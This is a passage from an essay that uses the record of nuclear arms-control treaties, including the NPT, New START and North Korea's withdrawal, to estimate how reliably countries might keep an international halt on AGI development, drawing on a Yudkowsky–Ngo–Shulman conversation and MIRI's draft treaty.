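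The doubt is reasonable, because other things also discouraged countries from building a bomb. Yudkowsky mentioned that not every country can mine uranium, that centrifuges for enriching it remained hard to build, and that a few great powers did not want other countries to have the weapons. Many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some of these conditions could have kept the number of nuclear-armed countries low without any treaty.

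North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. International pressure and inspections may well have slowed the programme, since the test came 21 years after North Korea joined, but they did not stop it.

Iran could be the next state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. By October 2026 Iranian legislators had registered ten proposals to withdraw (UA.News, *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). In November the chairman of parliament's security commission said the commission was ready to pass one quickly if the state decided to withdraw (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Iran still officially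 says it will not build nuclear weapons.

MIRI's draft AI treaty relies on military strikes as a last resort, and Iran is an example of one drawback. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran that Trump said was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that by May, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. The bombing may have set back the programme, but it left other governments knowing less about what remained.

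The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), attended by the treaty's 191 members, was the third in a row to end without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional dispute, which in 2026 concerned Iran. The treaty remains in force, so its members can keep its main promise without agreeing on a statement.

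### The American and Russian limits

In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says this helped create the conditions for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole category of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut strategic arsenals. The leaders' change of mind led to real dismantling. Shulman thinks they might also have agreed to verified destruction of biological weapons if they had not been rushing to deal with nuclear arms and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

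Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and did not commit to cutting arsenals. China has long wanted the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, to make substantial cuts before it accepts limits on its own 600 or so, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Trump said that once you have nuclear weapons, "it's very hard not to have them". Leaders can agree about the danger but still disagree about who should make cuts first.

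The last limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals have lapsed. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes how the treaty weakened in stages. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. According to NTI, Russia said it would keep to the main limits but stopped the remaining verification.

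In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, ending more than fifty years of limits that began in 1972. Keeping limits in place for that long had required the powers to replace one treaty with another several times.

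### How often the agreements failed

Only the nuclear record has events clear enough to count, and very few of them. The table includes three treaties that ended without a replacement: the one on missile defences, which the United States left in 2002 after about 30 years in force; the one on intermediate-range missiles, which it left in 2019 after about 31 years; and New START, which ended after about 15 years. The secret programmes in the table are those of Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The table leaves out Iran because Iran insists that its programme is civilian.

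| Event | Number | Period | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US–Russian nuclear treaty ended without a replacement | 3 | 76 treaty-years | 4% | 0.8% to 12% |
| An NPT member left and built a bomb | 1 | 56 years | 1.8% | 0.05% to 10% |
| An NPT member started a secret weapons programme | At least 3 | 56 years | 5% | 1% to 16% |

These intervals are wide even though they assume that failures are equally likely every year, which is surely false. The rate for members that left the treaty and built a bomb would be zero if North Korea had stayed, and it will double if Iran leaves and builds one.

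In the earlier model of an AI halt, a lapse rate of 4% would give people slightly better than even odds of reaching safety.

For the other two treaties, one can only give the share of members that the United States accused at a particular time. Its list for 2002 and 2003 included five of the roughly 150 members of the biological convention, or about 3%. This excludes Syria, which had signed the convention without ratifying it. In 2022 it accused four of the chemical convention's 193 members, or about 2%. These are one government's claims, and some have become weaker, such as its 2003 allegation that China had an advanced chemical weapons research programme. Most members also never wanted such weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence of how countries that do want them will behave. The Soviet Union, one of the biological convention's three depositaries, violated it on an enormous scale.

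### Giving up something valuable

Governments gave up biological and chemical weapons that the strongest of them could do without. With nuclear weapons, the great powers mainly kept their own and stopped other countries from getting them. A halt to AGI would require the United States and China to renounce something both want, so it looks more like nuclear disarmament, the part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its members have never carried out.

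But nobody has an AGI yet. Countries have found it much easier to refrain from acquiring nuclear weapons than to give them up, and a halt that began early enough would require only restraint. This is a good reason not to wait until one country has built an AGI and organised its army around it.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much money it can make. Ngo thought that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. Yudkowsky said that nuclear bombs didn't produce "streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere if someone turned the stream up past a point nobody could predict. When Ngo objected that nuclear power was in many ways a stream of gold, Yudkowsky compared reactors to narrow AI. Some reactor designs help countries get bombs, and building more reactors produces more wealth, but no reactor has an unmarked dial that makes its owner richer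 until the world ends.

Yudkowsky said he would be a lot more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if three things were true:

- More powerful AGI produced no more wealth than weaker AGI.
- AGI consisted entirely of hardware, with no software that people could keep making more efficient.
- The button that destroyed the world had a clear label.

A treaty can partly make up for the missing label by setting low limits, as MIRI's draft does. The first condition is harder to replace, because low limits make companies give up more money.

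### Chips and enriched uranium

Few organisations can make advanced chips, as with enriched uranium, and Yudkowsky accepted that this might allow governments to control the supply. But highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a country that has some must explain why, and inspectors can find traces of it by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A chip that trains a forbidden model looks the same as one that runs a shopping website, so inspectors have to learn what it is computing.

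Bombs also need roughly as much uranium as ever. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a task 44-fold in seven years. A 44-fold cut in the uranium needed for a bomb would have reduced the 25 kilograms to less than 600 grams, and inspectors would have had to look for much smaller thefts.

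Yudkowsky thought the great powers could cope with a 44-fold improvement. He believed that if governments controlled all the chips for neural networks, they could keep an AGI with the convenient properties of nuclear weapons locked up for seven years. He worried more about a new approach to AI, as important as the start of deep learning around 2006, that would force governments to lock down individual GPUs. Ngo didn't expect another change like that and wasn't sure the earlier one had been so sudden.

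One commenter on the conversation thought that controlling every GPU would be about as hard as preventing attacks in a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If so, the 1930s pessimist's view would be roughly right for AI, even though it was wrong about bombs.

### One violation

The world survived North Korea's bomb, the Soviet biological programme and Syria's sarin. A country that builds a nuclear weapon in secret still has to decide whether to use it, and other countries can deter it. If Yudkowsky is right about AGI, building the system would itself kill everyone, so other countries would have to stop the violator before it finished.

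Suppose countries kept an AI halt about as well as members have kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and finding a safe way to build AGI took twenty years. At the rate at which NPT members have left and built a bomb, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one comparable violation in that time. Few people would call the agreement safe if every violation were fatal. If only one in five were fatal, the risk of a fatal violation would be about 7%.

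An imperfect halt should still be compared with having no agreement. With the invented 30% yearly chance of catastrophe used earlier, there would be hardly any chance of surviving twenty years without one, so even an imperfect halt would improve the odds drastically. With a yearly chance of 5%, the risk over twenty years would be 64%. A halt that failed as often as the NPT's members have started secret programmes would carry a 66% risk over the same period if every such programme ended in disaster, so it would be no improvement. Whether the nuclear record is good enough therefore depends heavily on how often inspectors and rivals could stop a project once it had begun, as they did in Iraq and Libya but not in North Korea.

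The calm since 1945 may also owe something to luck. Ngo raised the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can observe only histories in which they survived, which would make past dangers look smaller than they were. Shulman dismissed such claims as "always dumb", and Yudkowsky was happy to do without them. Even if the idea is wrong, one good outcome is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was.

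Persuasion might make leaders as sure that AGI would kill them as they are that a nuclear war would destroy their own countries. But leaders have understood the consequences of nuclear war since people saw what happened to Hiroshima, and nobody can show them the equivalent for AGI. If one government remained unconvinced, it would be the most likely to build AGI.
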